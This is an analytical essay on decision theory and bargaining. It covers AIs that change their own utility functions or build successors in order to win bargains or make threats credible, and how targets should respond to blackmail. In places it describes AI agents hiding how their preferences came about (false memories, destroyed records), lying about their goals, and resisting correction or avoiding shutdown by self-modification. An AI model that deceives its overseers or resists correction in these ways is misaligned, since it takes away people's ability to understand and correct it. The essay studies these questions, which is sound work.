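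In that environment, each AI can gain a small advantage by giving a little more weight to whatever makes others treat it well and a little less to its original goals. Miller and colleagues argue that competition pushes the weight on the original goals towards zero. They compare this to a starving city where a wizard offers to free 70% of the people from hunger, choosing those who have mutilated themselves the most. Nearly everyone either accepts starvation or mutilates themselves almost to death. Both the citizens and the AIs would do better if they agreed on a limit, but an AI could cheat by showing its altered goals to only one neighbour. The surviving AIs might end up with much the same utility function, or they might remain different, for instance if aggressive AIs do well among passive ones but ruin each other.

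Miller and colleagues present all this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom, who introduced it, held that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that an extremely intelligent agent could want almost anything, including paperclips. Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions:

- The weak thesis is that for almost any combination of intelligence and goals, there is some environment in which an agent could have both.
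- The strong thesis is that almost any combination is compatible with any given environment.

They accept the weak thesis but reject the strong one, because an AI smart enough to see the advantages of changing its goals wouldn't remain a pure paperclip maximiser among powerful rivals who were watching it.

Whether this refutes the strong thesis depends on what "compatible" means. A brilliant paperclip maximiser can exist among such rivals for a while, since the argument begins with one. If the thesis is that its goals would last, the argument does supply counterexamples, but only where the AI can alter itself, others can see the result, and a better policy alone wouldn't work as well. More intelligence doesn't always make such a change more likely. It may help the AI understand the advantages of new goals, but it may also make the AI a better liar, or powerful enough to ignore its rivals.

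The paperclip story doesn't refute Bostrom's own thesis, which concerns which agents are logically possible. He had already noted that minds able to modify themselves might not keep every combination of intelligence and goals. For example, a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. The story is better evidence against the idea that an AI will always protect its goals, though Bostrom and Omohundro had both qualified that idea. Miller and colleagues add that nothing in their analysis weakens the case that such AIs would be dangerous.

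### Bargaining with a different attitude to risk

An AI can sometimes get a better deal by changing only its attitude to risk, without starting to care about anyone else. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. Each bargainer's gain is the utility they get from the agreement minus the utility they would have without one. Nash derived this rule from a few general requirements, including that it should never select an agreement when another would be better for both bargainers, and that it should treat identical bargainers alike.

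As an illustration, suppose that an AI and a Counterparty are dividing a supply of computing time, and that neither gets any if they fail to agree. The AI's share is x. Its utility is √x, which makes it risk-averse, since it values a certain quarter of the supply as highly as an even chance of getting all of it. The Counterparty is risk-neutral, with utility 1 − x. Nash's rule chooses the x that maximises

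**√x × (1 − x)**

which is 1/3. If the AI first changes its utility to x, the rule maximises x(1 − x) instead and gives it 1/2. Its old utility function also prefers this, rating a half at about 0.71 and a third at about 0.58. The AI has nothing further to do once it has its share, so in this example the change has no direct cost.

The rule favours the bargainer who is more willing to risk losing the deal. At an equal split, the original AI would accept about a 1% risk that the talks collapse for another hundredth of the supply, while the Counterparty would accept about 2%, so the Counterparty can hold out for more. When the AI's share has fallen to a third, each would accept about 1.5%, and neither has an advantage. Willingness to take risks may not help a bargainer in every case. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, question the consensus that less risk-averse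 bargainers are tougher.

Merely wanting the computing time more doesn't help the AI. If it multiplies its utility function by ten, every product becomes ten times as large, so the same division still has the largest product. The objector who made himself more sensitive gained because a considerate person was adding his harm to other people's, but Nash's rule doesn't compare how strongly the two bargainers feel.

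The AI shouldn't become fond of risk either. If its utility were x², and the bargainers could agree to draw lots, Nash's rule would have them toss a coin for the whole supply. By the AI's original preferences, that coin toss is worth 0.5, which is less than the value of the third of the supply it would have received without any change.

If the Counterparty is also risk-averse, with utility √(1 − x), it has the same incentive to change its preferences. The table shows the AI's share in each case.

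| | Counterparty stays risk-averse | Counterparty becomes risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays risk-averse | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| AI becomes risk-neutral | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Each AI does better by changing its goals, whatever the other does, but if both change, they get what they would have had if neither had. The damage comes later, because their Successors are risk-neutral about everything. Given a choice between a certain 45% of some later supply and a 50% chance of all of it, a Successor takes the gamble, even though under the original utility function the certain share is worth 0.67 and the gamble 0.5.

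Economists had already studied these incentives in bargainers who lie. In *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, Crawford and Varian (1979) considered people who misreport their utility functions when Nash's rule determines the division. If two people are dividing a single good, each does best to claim the least risk-averse utility function the rules permit, whatever the other claims, so they split the good equally.

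With several goods, a bargainer can also lie about which of them he likes. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, shows that mutual lying can still produce a reasonable division under a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's. Roughly, the lying game always has an equilibrium with the same division that a market would reach if both bargainers had equal incomes and traded according to their true preferences.

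A bargainer does better by successfully lying about its preferences than by changing them, because it gets the larger share and keeps the preferences that suit it in other situations. An AI has reason to actually change its preferences when the counterparty can inspect its code, since inspection might expose a lie.

### Which agents would alter themselves

An AI can weigh such a change sensibly only if it judges the results by its present goals and foresees how its altered self will behave. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* what happens if its designers leave out either requirement. In their model, an agent chooses at each step both an action and the utility function it will have at the next step. They compare three ways the agent could value the future.

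| Agent | Judges future events by | Expects its future actions to follow | Attitude to altering its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goals | Present or future goals | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present goals | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Its future goals | Avoids harmful changes |

One of their examples is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can give itself a utility function that returns the maximum whatever happens on the board. A hedonistic agent types the command, and then needs only to stop anyone from changing it back. An ignorant agent is indifferent, because it expects to play chess equally well afterwards. A realistic agent leaves the bug alone, because it foresees that its altered self would have no reason to win, which is bad by its present goals. In a negotiation,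 a hedonistic AI would make itself fully satisfied with any share, and might well get nothing.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, its later choices remain optimal by its original goals, whatever changes it makes to itself. The drawback, they say, is that if the designers got the goals wrong, such an agent will resist having them corrected.

The proof assumes that what the agent observes next can depend on its actions in the world but not on how it has altered itself. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption, and think it reasonable if the agent's internals are fairly secure. But it excludes cases where an enemy reads the agent's code and calls off an attack, or where programmers read it and decide not to switch the agent off. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Omohundro's third exception.

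Without the assumption, a realistic agent would sometimes change its goals, for the same reasons that otherwise lead it to preserve them. In the nuclear illustration, it would value the change at −1.5 and doing nothing at −5, so it would give itself a preference for retaliating. An ignorant agent would make such changes too readily. It would see that the change deters the enemy, but it would expect to follow its present goals and not retaliate if an attack came anyway. It would therefore value the change at −1. If retaliating left it with −60 instead of −15, the change would actually be worth −6, which is worse than the −5 from doing nothing, but the ignorant agent would still make it.

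### When updateless agents approve of their successors

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that follows UDT would be content for its later selves to keep following it. They say a set of properties "tiles" if agents with those properties have no motive to change them. This condition resembles Meacham's test of whether a rule recommends itself, and CDT fails both.

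They begin with UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. For any policy that involves altering oneself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without the alteration. If results depend only on behaviour, the second policy is just as good, so the agent never strictly prefers to alter itself. In one of their examples, a robot could modify its circuits with a soldering iron, or it could pretend to in a way that no outside observer could detect, and then act as the modified robot would have acted.

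Demski and colleagues call the condition about results "Policy Fairness". A fair world may punish an agent for walking east, since it could have walked somewhere else, but not for being written in C++ rather than Python. They argue that any theorem of this kind needs a condition like this, because otherwise the world could punish agents for staying as they are. The villain with the scanner isn't fair in this sense, and neither is a programmer who switches off an AI for wanting only paperclips, however well it would have behaved.

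The division of computing time shows why this condition matters. If the Counterparty can predict the AI's policy, an updateless AI could insist on half, as a risk-neutral AI would, without changing its utility function. If the two instead submit to a mediator who reads their utility functions and applies Nash's rule, the AI gets a third unless it changes its utility function, because the mediator doesn't consider what the AI would have insisted on.

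Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses only the best response to the present observation and treats the agent's other choices as uncertain, so it has trouble coordinating with itself. Suppose an agent must choose a red or a green button twice, and the experimenter wipes its memory of the first choice and tells it which try it is on. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably chooses red on the other try, it chooses red on this one too. A UDT 1.0 agent therefore has a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

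Demski and colleagues prove that an agent following UDT 1.0 has no motive to alter itself in a fair world where these coordination failures don't arise, but they admit that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. Another theorem requires less foresight, since the agent needs to know only that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, not which actions it will take. This is closer to the position of anyone who builds a successor to solve problems they haven't yet solved.

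The theorem still requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choices at least as highly as it would if it already knew them. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They also limit each alteration to changing the agent's response to one observation, whereas a new utility function would usually change many responses at once.

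## Ignoring threats: the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the Creators so far changed themselves to make their own threats or demands more convincing. But the target of a threat can also choose what kind of agent to be, and threatening it may be pointless if nobody expects it to give way. The owner who ordered her manager to sell exactly 4, whatever the rival did, was using this defence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to develop functional decision theory, thinks rational agents in general should treat threats this way. He adds a third move, Nuke, to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If either player chooses it, both get −100. *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*, a forum post that disputes his argument, quotes it in full. With the other payoffs as before, and the Creator's first, the game looks like this:

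| | Counterparty cooperates | Counterparty defects | Counterparty nukes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | −100, −100 |
| Creator defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |
| Creator nukes | −100, −100 | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

The players might be programs that can read each other's code, or politicians with a record of doing what they say.

### Why nobody threatens a rock

Suppose the Counterparty plans to defect if the Creator cooperates and to press Nuke otherwise. A Creator that takes this plan as given gets 0 by cooperating and −100 by doing anything else, so it cooperates. The Counterparty then gets 3.

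If we replace the Creator with a rock that has "defect" written on it, the rock cannot respond to the plan. A Counterparty that adopted the plan would have to press Nuke and get −100, when it could have got 1 by defecting. It therefore doesn't adopt the plan, and the rock gets 1, which is more than the Creator that understood the threat got.

Yudkowsky argues that behaving like a rock is simple and takes little effort, so a rational agent should never do worse than a rock. The only reason to plan to press Nuke is that the plan might make somebody cooperate. A Creator that would never cooperate because of such a plan removes that reason, so it shouldn't build into itself a capacity to give in to threats.

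The agent shouldn't be like a rock in every respect, though, because a rock that always defects never gets the payoff of 2 that each player would get from mutual cooperation. Yudkowsky therefore thinks an agent should be able to respond to offers that benefit both sides, for instance by cooperating with a program whose code shows that it will cooperate in return.

Suppose each kind of Creator meets an opportunist, a Counterparty that reads the Creator's code and then adopts whatever plan earns it the most.

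| Creator | What the opportunist does | Creator gets | Opportunist gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts offers and yields to threats | Threatens to nuke, then defects | 0 | 3 |
| Always defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |
| Accepts offers but ignores threats | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |

The Creator has to tell offers from threats. "Cooperate, or I'll defect" is also a conditional demand, and a Creator that ignored it would again get only 1. The difference is that the opportunist would defect even against a rock, because defecting is its best reply, but would never nuke one. So the Creator can work out what the Counterparty would do to a rock and ignore any threat to do worse.

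### Blackmail that depends on a prediction

A threatener who cannot read the target's code may still be able to predict what the target will do. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it, but the agent can by sending her $1,000 within 24 hours. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The program then notifies the agent by letter.

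A CDT agent pays, because once it has read the letter, it can only choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer predicts this and runs the program. Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, the same agent would give up anything worth less than $1,000 to bind itself to refuse.

A UDT agent compares policies using the beliefs it had before the letter came. If the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, an agent whose policy is to pay gets a letter and loses $1,000, while one whose policy is to refuse gets no letter and loses nothing. The UDT agent therefore refuses.

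An FDT agent also refuses. It considers what would be true if its decision procedure refused when given a letter. The blackmailer would have predicted the refusal and left the program alone, so the agent compares losing $1,000 with never having received the letter it is holding. It also does not want to switch to CDT while it deals with the letter, because a blackmailer would have reason to target an agent that would make such a switch.

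Now suppose that the blackmailer predicts correctly with probability p, whichever policy the agent has.

| Agent's policy | Chance of a letter | Loss if a letter comes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | p | $1,000 | $1,000 × p |
| Refuse | 1 − p | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 × (1 − p) |

Refusing is better if 1,000,000(1 − p) is less than 1,000p, which means that

**p > 1,000,000 / 1,001,000, or about 99.9%**

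Below that, UDT and FDT agents pay as well. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an agent who would pay always gets a letter, and their threshold is almost the same. If the blackmailer wrongly picks out a refuser 0.09% of the time, refusing loses $900 on average and the agent refuses. They say the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but this looks like a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would lose only $110.

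The threshold is so high because exposure is a thousand times as bad as paying, so refusing has to make letters more than a thousand times rarer. If the demand is d and the harm is h, refusing is best when p is above h/(h + d). With the harm fixed at $1,000,000, the thresholds are:

| Demand | Refusing is best if accuracy is above |
|---|---|
| $1 | 99.9999% |
| $1,000 | 99.9% |
| $100,000 | 90.9% |
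| $500,000 | 66.7% |

A blackmailer who demands little is therefore harder to refuse than one who demands a lot. If the blackmailer ran the program on everyone without trying to predict what they would do, even a UDT agent would pay, because refusing would not prevent any letters.

But she has her own $1,000,000 to lose, so she should run the program only if she is more than 99.9% sure of being paid. How sure she can be depends partly on how many people pay. Suppose half of all agents would. When she predicts that someone will pay, she is right with probability p, so she goes ahead only if p is above 99.9%, which is exactly when refusing is best. If 99% of agents would pay, an accuracy of about 91% is enough for her to go ahead, because nearly everyone she picks will pay anyway. Against a blackmailer with that accuracy, an agent does better to pay like the rest, so refusal works better as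 a defence when it is common.

### Refusing out of pride

A CDT agent will also refuse if it has the right preferences. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that Stormy could blackmail Donald over an indiscretion, though she too would suffer if it came out. If Donald were so proud that he would rather let them both suffer than pay, refusing would be his best choice by ordinary standards, and Stormy would leave him alone if she knew this. Schwarz argues that CDT agents with a vengeful streak are blackmailed as rarely as FDT agents. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would use CDT and make the agent care what happens to others. The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise.

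In the mechanical case, the Creator would have to give itself an aversion to paying equivalent to losing more than $999,000. Judged by its original preferences, it would then do exactly as well against this blackmailer as an agent whose policy is to refuse. But its pride would be the same however accurate the blackmailer was. If she is right only 95% of the time, the proud agent still refuses and loses $50,000 on average, while an FDT agent pays and loses $950.

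One of Schwarz's readers objected that this approach abandons the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategies, and so leaves no standard for evaluating decision theories. The objection is fair if we can judge only by the new preferences. But a Creator that builds an agent with pride still has its old preferences, and can use them to compare the proud CDT agent with the FDT agent.

### Whether to refuse once the letter has come

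Schwarz doesn't think that an agent without such pride should refuse. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would keep it secret. She is extremely good at predicting people, though not infallible, and you are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. A supporter of FDT says that if you were the kind of person who refuses, you probably wouldn't have been blackmailed. Schwarz answers that not being blackmailed isn't one of your options.

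The reply is that an agent's policy determines how often it faces such a choice. Suppose ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000 and the blackmailer makes one mistake in ten million. Out of ten million people who would refuse to pay, about one gets a letter, so the group loses about $1,000,000. Ten million people who would pay lose about $10,000,000 in total. The refuser who gets the letter would have been far better off paying, but the refusers as a group lose only a tenth as much as the payers do.

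Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well its followers do in a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them. Among people who already have a letter, those who pay do better. He admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

One of Schwarz's readers pointed out that FDT recommends paying the $1 if the blackmailer isn't reliable enough. Schwarz agreed, but he still thinks refusing is wrong when the blackmailer is reliable enough for FDT to recommend it, as in the illustration. Another reader argued that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, no one who would refuse ever gets a letter, so the case in which FDT does badly is impossible. Schwarz had meant the blackmailer to be fallible, which makes the case rare but possible.

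A third reply is that the person reading the letter may be a hypothetical version of you in the blackmailer's reasoning, whose refusal keeps the letter from ever being sent. Schwarz says he is sure he is real. An artificial agent might be less sure if the blackmailer could predict it by running a copy. If it cared about the original, even CDT could give it a reason to refuse, since the copy's refusal would cause the blackmailer to leave the original alone. This wouldn't help an agent whose blackmailer predicts it in some other way, such as from its past behaviour.

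### A theory of commitment

Both sides agree that an agent should bind itself to refuse if it can do so before the blackmailer makes her prediction. In 2026, one writer sympathetic to FDT and UDT proposed building on this agreement by treating both as theories of commitment. Decision theory would then cover which choices are rational, while a theory of commitment would cover how an agent should bind its later self.

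On this proposal, an agent makes one general commitment as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. After that, it refuses blackmailers and pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, as an FDT agent would. It can admit that paying the blackmailer would now be better for it, and still refuse because of the commitment. The rule is close to Meacham's, but Meacham offered his as an account of rational choice.

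Schwarz could accept much of this, since he grants that people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. But the two readings differ about an agent that never made the commitment. An FDT agent refuses even if it had never thought about blackmail before opening the letter. A CDT agent gains nothing by extending its commitment to predictions already made. The proposal plays down this difference for humans, on the grounds that nobody has been predicting them closely enough for it to matter.

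The proposal also depends on people being able to commit themselves just by deciding to. They can to some extent, as when someone gets up early because she resolved to the night before. Kavka's toxin puzzle suggests that committing this way is harder when people can foresee having no reason to follow through, and accepting ruin to save $1 would be harder still.

### Choosing acts and choosing policies

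Schwarz points out that FDT favors refusing for an odd reason. Refusing looks good because it leads to a situation in which no letter comes, but in that situation the agent doesn't refuse anything. This is no longer odd if the agent is evaluating the policy "refuse if a letter comes", since that policy can affect what others do even if no letter ever comes. The house buyer's readiness to refuse $17,000 worked the same way.

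Yudkowsky and Soares write their equations for single acts and say that choosing policies instead would make no difference to the cases in their paper, including mechanical blackmail. Choosing policies can matter when copies of an agent are in different positions.

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* gives the example of an agent that plays a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma against its clone. One of them, chosen at random, is the guard and the other is the inmate. Each learns its role, and they can't communicate. In this table the inmate's payoff comes first.

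| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

Suppose the agent learns it is the guard. Under the version of FDT that chooses acts, it considers what would follow if its procedure gave a different output for the input "you are the guard". The inmate runs the same procedure on a different input, and a procedure can give different outputs for different inputs without contradiction. The guard therefore treats the inmate's choice as fixed. Defecting is then better for the guard by 2 if the inmate cooperates and by 4 if the inmate defects. The inmate reasons likewise, so both defect and get −1 and 0.

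An agent that chooses a policy decides what to do in both roles at once. It has an even chance of each role, so its four possible policies are worth:

| Policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 3.5 |
| Cooperate only as guard | 0.5 |
| Cooperate only as inmate | 0.5 |
| Defect in both roles | −0.5 |

It cooperates in both. An agent that chose acts and knew that this game was coming would want to switch to choosing policies. The post first presented this as an advantage of UDT over FDT, until a commenter pointed out the footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer policies. UDT 1.0 has a similar weakness, which Dai corrected in UDT 1.1.

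The same weakness can leave an agent open to threats. Suppose a blackmailer can send differently worded letters to two copies of an agent, one in Paris and one in Rome. She demands $1,000 from each and exposes any copy that refuses, which makes that copy lose $1,000,000. Exposing a copy costs her very little, so she writes to both if she predicts that at least one will pay. If the Paris copy expects the Rome copy to pay, it expects to receive its own letter whatever it does, so it pays. The Rome copy does the same, and each loses $1,000. If the copies followed a single policy that covered both letters, they would refuse in both cities and the blackmailer would not write to either.

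### What the threatener would do to a rock

The argument for ignoring threats depends on the threatener not carrying out the threat against someone who never yields. This is plausible in mechanical blackmail, where publishing the information also ruins the blackmailer, and in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who presses Nuke also gets −100. Yudkowsky makes an exception for opponents who want to punish certain ways of making decisions, even at a loss to themselves. *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* adds the possibility of a threatener who occasionally nukes a player who never yields, to keep its other victims convinced that they should surrender.

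Even a few such threateners can spoil the defence. In the illustration with the opportunists, a Creator that ignores threats gets 2 each time, while one that yields gets 0. If 2% of the opportunists would nuke a Creator that ignored them, ignoring threats would average slightly less than 0. Yielding would then be better, unless the Creator could deter the other opportunists by refusing only some of the time.

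The argument also assumes that the threatener chooses its plan after learning or predicting how the target will respond. Suppose instead that the Counterparty fixed its plan without considering who the target would be, and can no longer change it. The Creator's policy then had no influence on the plan, and the Creator gets 0 if it cooperates and −100 if it does anything else, so CDT, UDT and FDT agents would all cooperate.

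## A successor built to want to punish

If yielding is the best response to a threatener whose plan is already fixed, threateners have a reason to fix their plans early. A threatener, here called the Creator, can do this thoroughly by turning itself into, or building, a Successor that truly prefers to punish anyone who doesn't yield. The target, called the Counterparty, can't hope that the Successor is bluffing, because it wants to punish.

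*Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* describes a similar threatener, which nukes the occasional rock as a warning to its other victims. According to the post, this threat has changed the game into Hawk-Dove, also called Chicken, and the threatener is also a rock, one that always plays Hawk. The author asks whether a follower of a logical decision theory would let both players be nuked or sensibly play Dove.

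For a threatener with ordinary preferences, nuking a rock is 101 worse than defecting, while each victim who cooperates instead of defecting gains it 2. Nuking a rock is therefore worthwhile only if it gets at least 51 other victims to cooperate instead of defecting. A Successor that values nuking rocks for its own sake will do it even with no other victims to influence, so it is harder to deal with.

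### What counts as a threat

Advice to ignore threats is useful only to a target that can recognise one. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. This counts as a threat under at least three tests.

Under the cost test, which is common in game theory, a plan is a threat if carrying it out would hurt the threatener as well as the target. Pressing the button would hurt both Alice and her target, so she is making a threat. A bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage is not making a threat, because it would rather have the house than a bad loan. The test also covers some plans that few people would call threats, such as a responder's plan to refuse an offer of $1 in the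 Ultimatum Game, which would hurt both players.

The response test comes from *planecrash*, an online story by Yudkowsky. People in the fictional world of dath ilan regard a threat as a harm that someone would plan only because they expect the target to give in. Their government therefore imposes only penalties that it would have reason to impose even when deterrence has failed. It can exile murderers, because exile protects everyone else even if it deters nobody. Readers of the story contrasted this with crucifying people who don't pay their taxes, which achieves nothing unless others pay out of fear.

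One reader suggested asking how a robber would treat a victim he knew to be deaf. If the robber would shoot the deaf man and take the money, he does a hearing victim a favour by explaining what he wants. If he would give up and leave, he is threatening the hearing victim, who would be better off if the robber thought him deaf.

The baseline test is whether the plan would leave the target worse off than by default. *Factors of extortion scenarios* uses it to separate extortion from trade, and suggests that the default might be whatever Alice would do if she pursued only her own interests, though it concedes that the notion is vague. By that standard, she would have left Bob alone. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion if a selfish person would have walked past, yet most people are better off with it.

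Suppose that before approaching Bob, Alice comes to enjoy ruining people who refuse to pay her. Ruining each one is worth $600 to her, so if Bob refuses, pressing the button leaves her $100 better off.

| Test | Alice as she was | Alice after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Threat: pressing loses her $500 | No threat: pressing gains her $100 |
| Response | Threat: pressing is pointless once Bob has refused | No threat: she has her own reason to press |
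| Baseline | Threat: by default she leaves Bob alone | Depends on which preferences set the default |

Alice is now only warning Bob according to the cost and response tests, as the bank warns the homeowner. The result of the baseline test depends on whether her new or old preferences set the default. If her new preferences set it, she would ruin Bob by default, and his $1,000 buys her restraint as in an ordinary purchase. If her old preferences set it, she is still extorting money from him.

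She would not have acquired her taste unless she expected people to pay, so acquiring it fails the response test even though pressing the button no longer does. Mikhail Samin, who has written about how followers of logical decision theories should handle threats, includes such cases in his definition of a threat. In his view, people who act in their own interests, and not to make you do something, aren't threatening you unless an earlier agent that didn't share their preferences turned itself into them in order to influence you.

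Bob can't avoid looking into the history of Alice's taste by asking only whether she aims the harm at him. Someone who builds a road through your planet because that is the fastest route harms you incidentally, while someone who chooses the route only because you would hate it harms you on purpose. Alice harms Bob on purpose wherever her taste came from. Bob also needs to know whether a policy of refusing would have kept her from acquiring the taste, and he can't infer this from her present cruelty.

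The cost and response tests also classify the nuclear defender's retaliation as a threat, because it loses the defender a further 5 and is worth planning only if it deters. An aggressor could therefore call deterrence a threat and resolve to ignore it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes retaliation as a response to something uncooperative or harmful that the other side has done, whereas Bob has only kept his money. The post suggests that people accept retaliation mainly because most of them are better off where it is possible, while extortion makes most of them worse off.

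### When refusing pays

Suppose a target gets 1 from ordinary play, 0 from yielding to a punisher and −100 from being nuked. A share *s* of the other players punish refusers whether or not targets generally yield. Another share *t* become punishers, or build them, only if targets yield. The target can't tell the two kinds of punisher apart.

- A target that always yields gets 1 − *s* − *t* on average, because it gets nothing from either kind.
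- A target that always refuses gets (1 − *s*) − 100*s*, because the players who would have become punishers play normally, but the others nuke it.

Refusing is better only when

**t > 100s**

| Punish regardless (*s*) | Punish only if targets yield (*t*) | Always yield | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.949 | 0.899 |
| 0.1% | 15% | 0.849 | 0.899 |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.950 | 0.990 |

A UDT target applies this rule using the shares it would have estimated before it met anyone. A CDT target yields to any punisher it meets, because by then it can only choose between 0 and −100. If it can make a visible commitment beforehand, it applies the same rule, but counts in *t* only the punishers that the commitment would stop people from creating.

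When two punishers meet, each also demands that the other yield, and both get −100. If everyone else yields, a punisher gets 3 from each of them, while a player who yields gets 1 from each other player who yields and 0 from each punisher. Punishing and yielding do equally well when one player in 51 is a punisher. If punishers are more common than that, nobody gains by becoming one. If *s* and *t* add up to one in 51, refusing is better only if fewer than about one player in 5,000 punishes regardless.

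One participant in the forum discussion described a more prudent extorter that cooperates with its own kind and leaves rocks alone. It would avoid most of these losses and could become more common, but it would not threaten a target that never yields.

A Creator deciding whether to build a punisher faces a similar calculation. It gets 1 from ordinary play. If it builds the punisher, it gets 3 if the target yields and −100 if the target refuses. If *r* is the chance of a refusal, building the punisher is better than ordinary play only if 3(1 − *r*) − 100*r* is more than 1, so *r* must be below about 1.9%.

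A CDT Creator would build such a successor if it expected fewer refusals than that. A UDT Creator may have a further reason to hold back. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an agent whose choice is strongly correlated with other people's may expect more extortion from them if it extorts. An updateless Alice might reason as if she were equally likely to be Bob, even though she knows that she holds the button. A policy of extortion would then be as likely to lose her $1,000 as to gain it, and any refusal would cost the two of them $10,500 in total.

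### A successor that doesn't mind an impasse

The target has less to lose when the Successor merely likes it if talks fail. In this illustration, two players are dividing 10 units, and neither gets any unless they agree. Nash's rule gives each of them 5. One player then builds a Successor that values an impasse at 4, perhaps because it enjoys watching stubborn people go home with nothing. If the Successor's share is x, it now gains only x − 4 from an agreement. The rule therefore maximises

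**(x − 4) × (10 − x)**

which gives the Successor 7 and the target 3.

A target that can make the final offer needn't accept this. The Successor still prefers 5 to an impasse, so the target can insist on an equal split and get it. The target's position is harder when the Successor can make a final demand for 7. If the target accepts with probability p, the Creator expects 7p, because the Creator itself values an impasse at nothing. When p is below 5/7, or about 71%, this is less than the 5 the Creator would have had without the Successor. A target that accepts just under 5/7 of such demands therefore removes the Creator's reason to build the Successor, provided the Creator can foresee this. If someone builds such a Successor anyway, the target still gets 3 most of the time.

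The calculation uses the Creator's payoff because the Creator decides whether to build the Successor. By the Successor's own preferences, demanding 7 is worth 7p + 4(1 − p), which is more than 5 whenever p is above 1/3. To make the Successor regret its demand, a target would have to refuse two-thirds of the time. The target's average payoff would then fall from about 2.1 to 1, and the extra refusals would not deter the Creator any further, since the Creator already had no reason to build the Successor.

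The target may be unable to deter the Successor by refusing its demands. If the Successor valued an impasse at 6, Nash's rule would give it 8, and it would prefer demanding 8 to an equal split however often the target refused. The Creator can give the Successor any preferences it likes, but it uses its own existing preferences to decide whether to do so. It would therefore still have nothing to gain if the target accepted fewer than 5/8 of the demands.

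Counterthreats work in the same way. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob might have a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, ruining him costs her $2,500. A taste worth $600 is then not enough to make her press her button, but she could have chosen a taste worth $2,600 just as easily. By her original preferences, she would still lose $2,500 each time someone refused, so she may decide to leave her tastes alone.

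Some people have an innocent reason not to fear an impasse, such as an offer from someone else worth 4. They will also ask for 7, and a target that can't identify them loses about 0.86 on average for each one by sometimes refusing. But it saves 2 for each Successor that this policy deters someone from building. Sometimes refusing is therefore worthwhile if there would otherwise be more than about 43 manufactured demands for every 100 innocent ones. In the nuclear case, it took 100 manufactured punishers for every natural one to make outright refusal worthwhile, because being nuked is much worse than losing 3 units.

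### Hidden origins and mixed motives

These examples suggest a general rule of ignoring manufactured preferences and treating their owner as if it had never acquired them. Schelling's house buyer wanted the seller to know all about his bet, but under this rule a Creator wants targets to see its Successor's preference without learning where it came from. The Creator might destroy the records or make the change years before it needs the preference. Miller and colleagues' paperclip maximiser could have left false memories, so that its Successor would sincerely deny having been altered.

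The disguise has to be very good when a refusal is disastrous for the Creator as well. If targets refuse the punishers they recognise as manufactured, and recognise even 2% of them, building one no longer benefits the Creator. Targets may also refuse some natural punishers by mistake. If they refuse 2% of these, they lose an average of 2 for each natural punisher they meet, but the policy still does better than always yielding if *t* is more than twice *s*. Refusing a random 2% of all punishers would do equally well, so targets can deter Creators even if they can't tell manufactured punishers from natural ones.

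Preferences can also have several causes. A Creator with a warehouse to protect might build a guard that likes hurting intruders, then notice that the guard is also useful for collecting money from the neighbours. Katz made a similar point about sales contracts, which can commit a salesman even though the firm wrote them only to motivate him. If the Creator would have built the same guard even if nobody ever yielded, refusing prevents nothing, and the target should treat the guard like a natural punisher.

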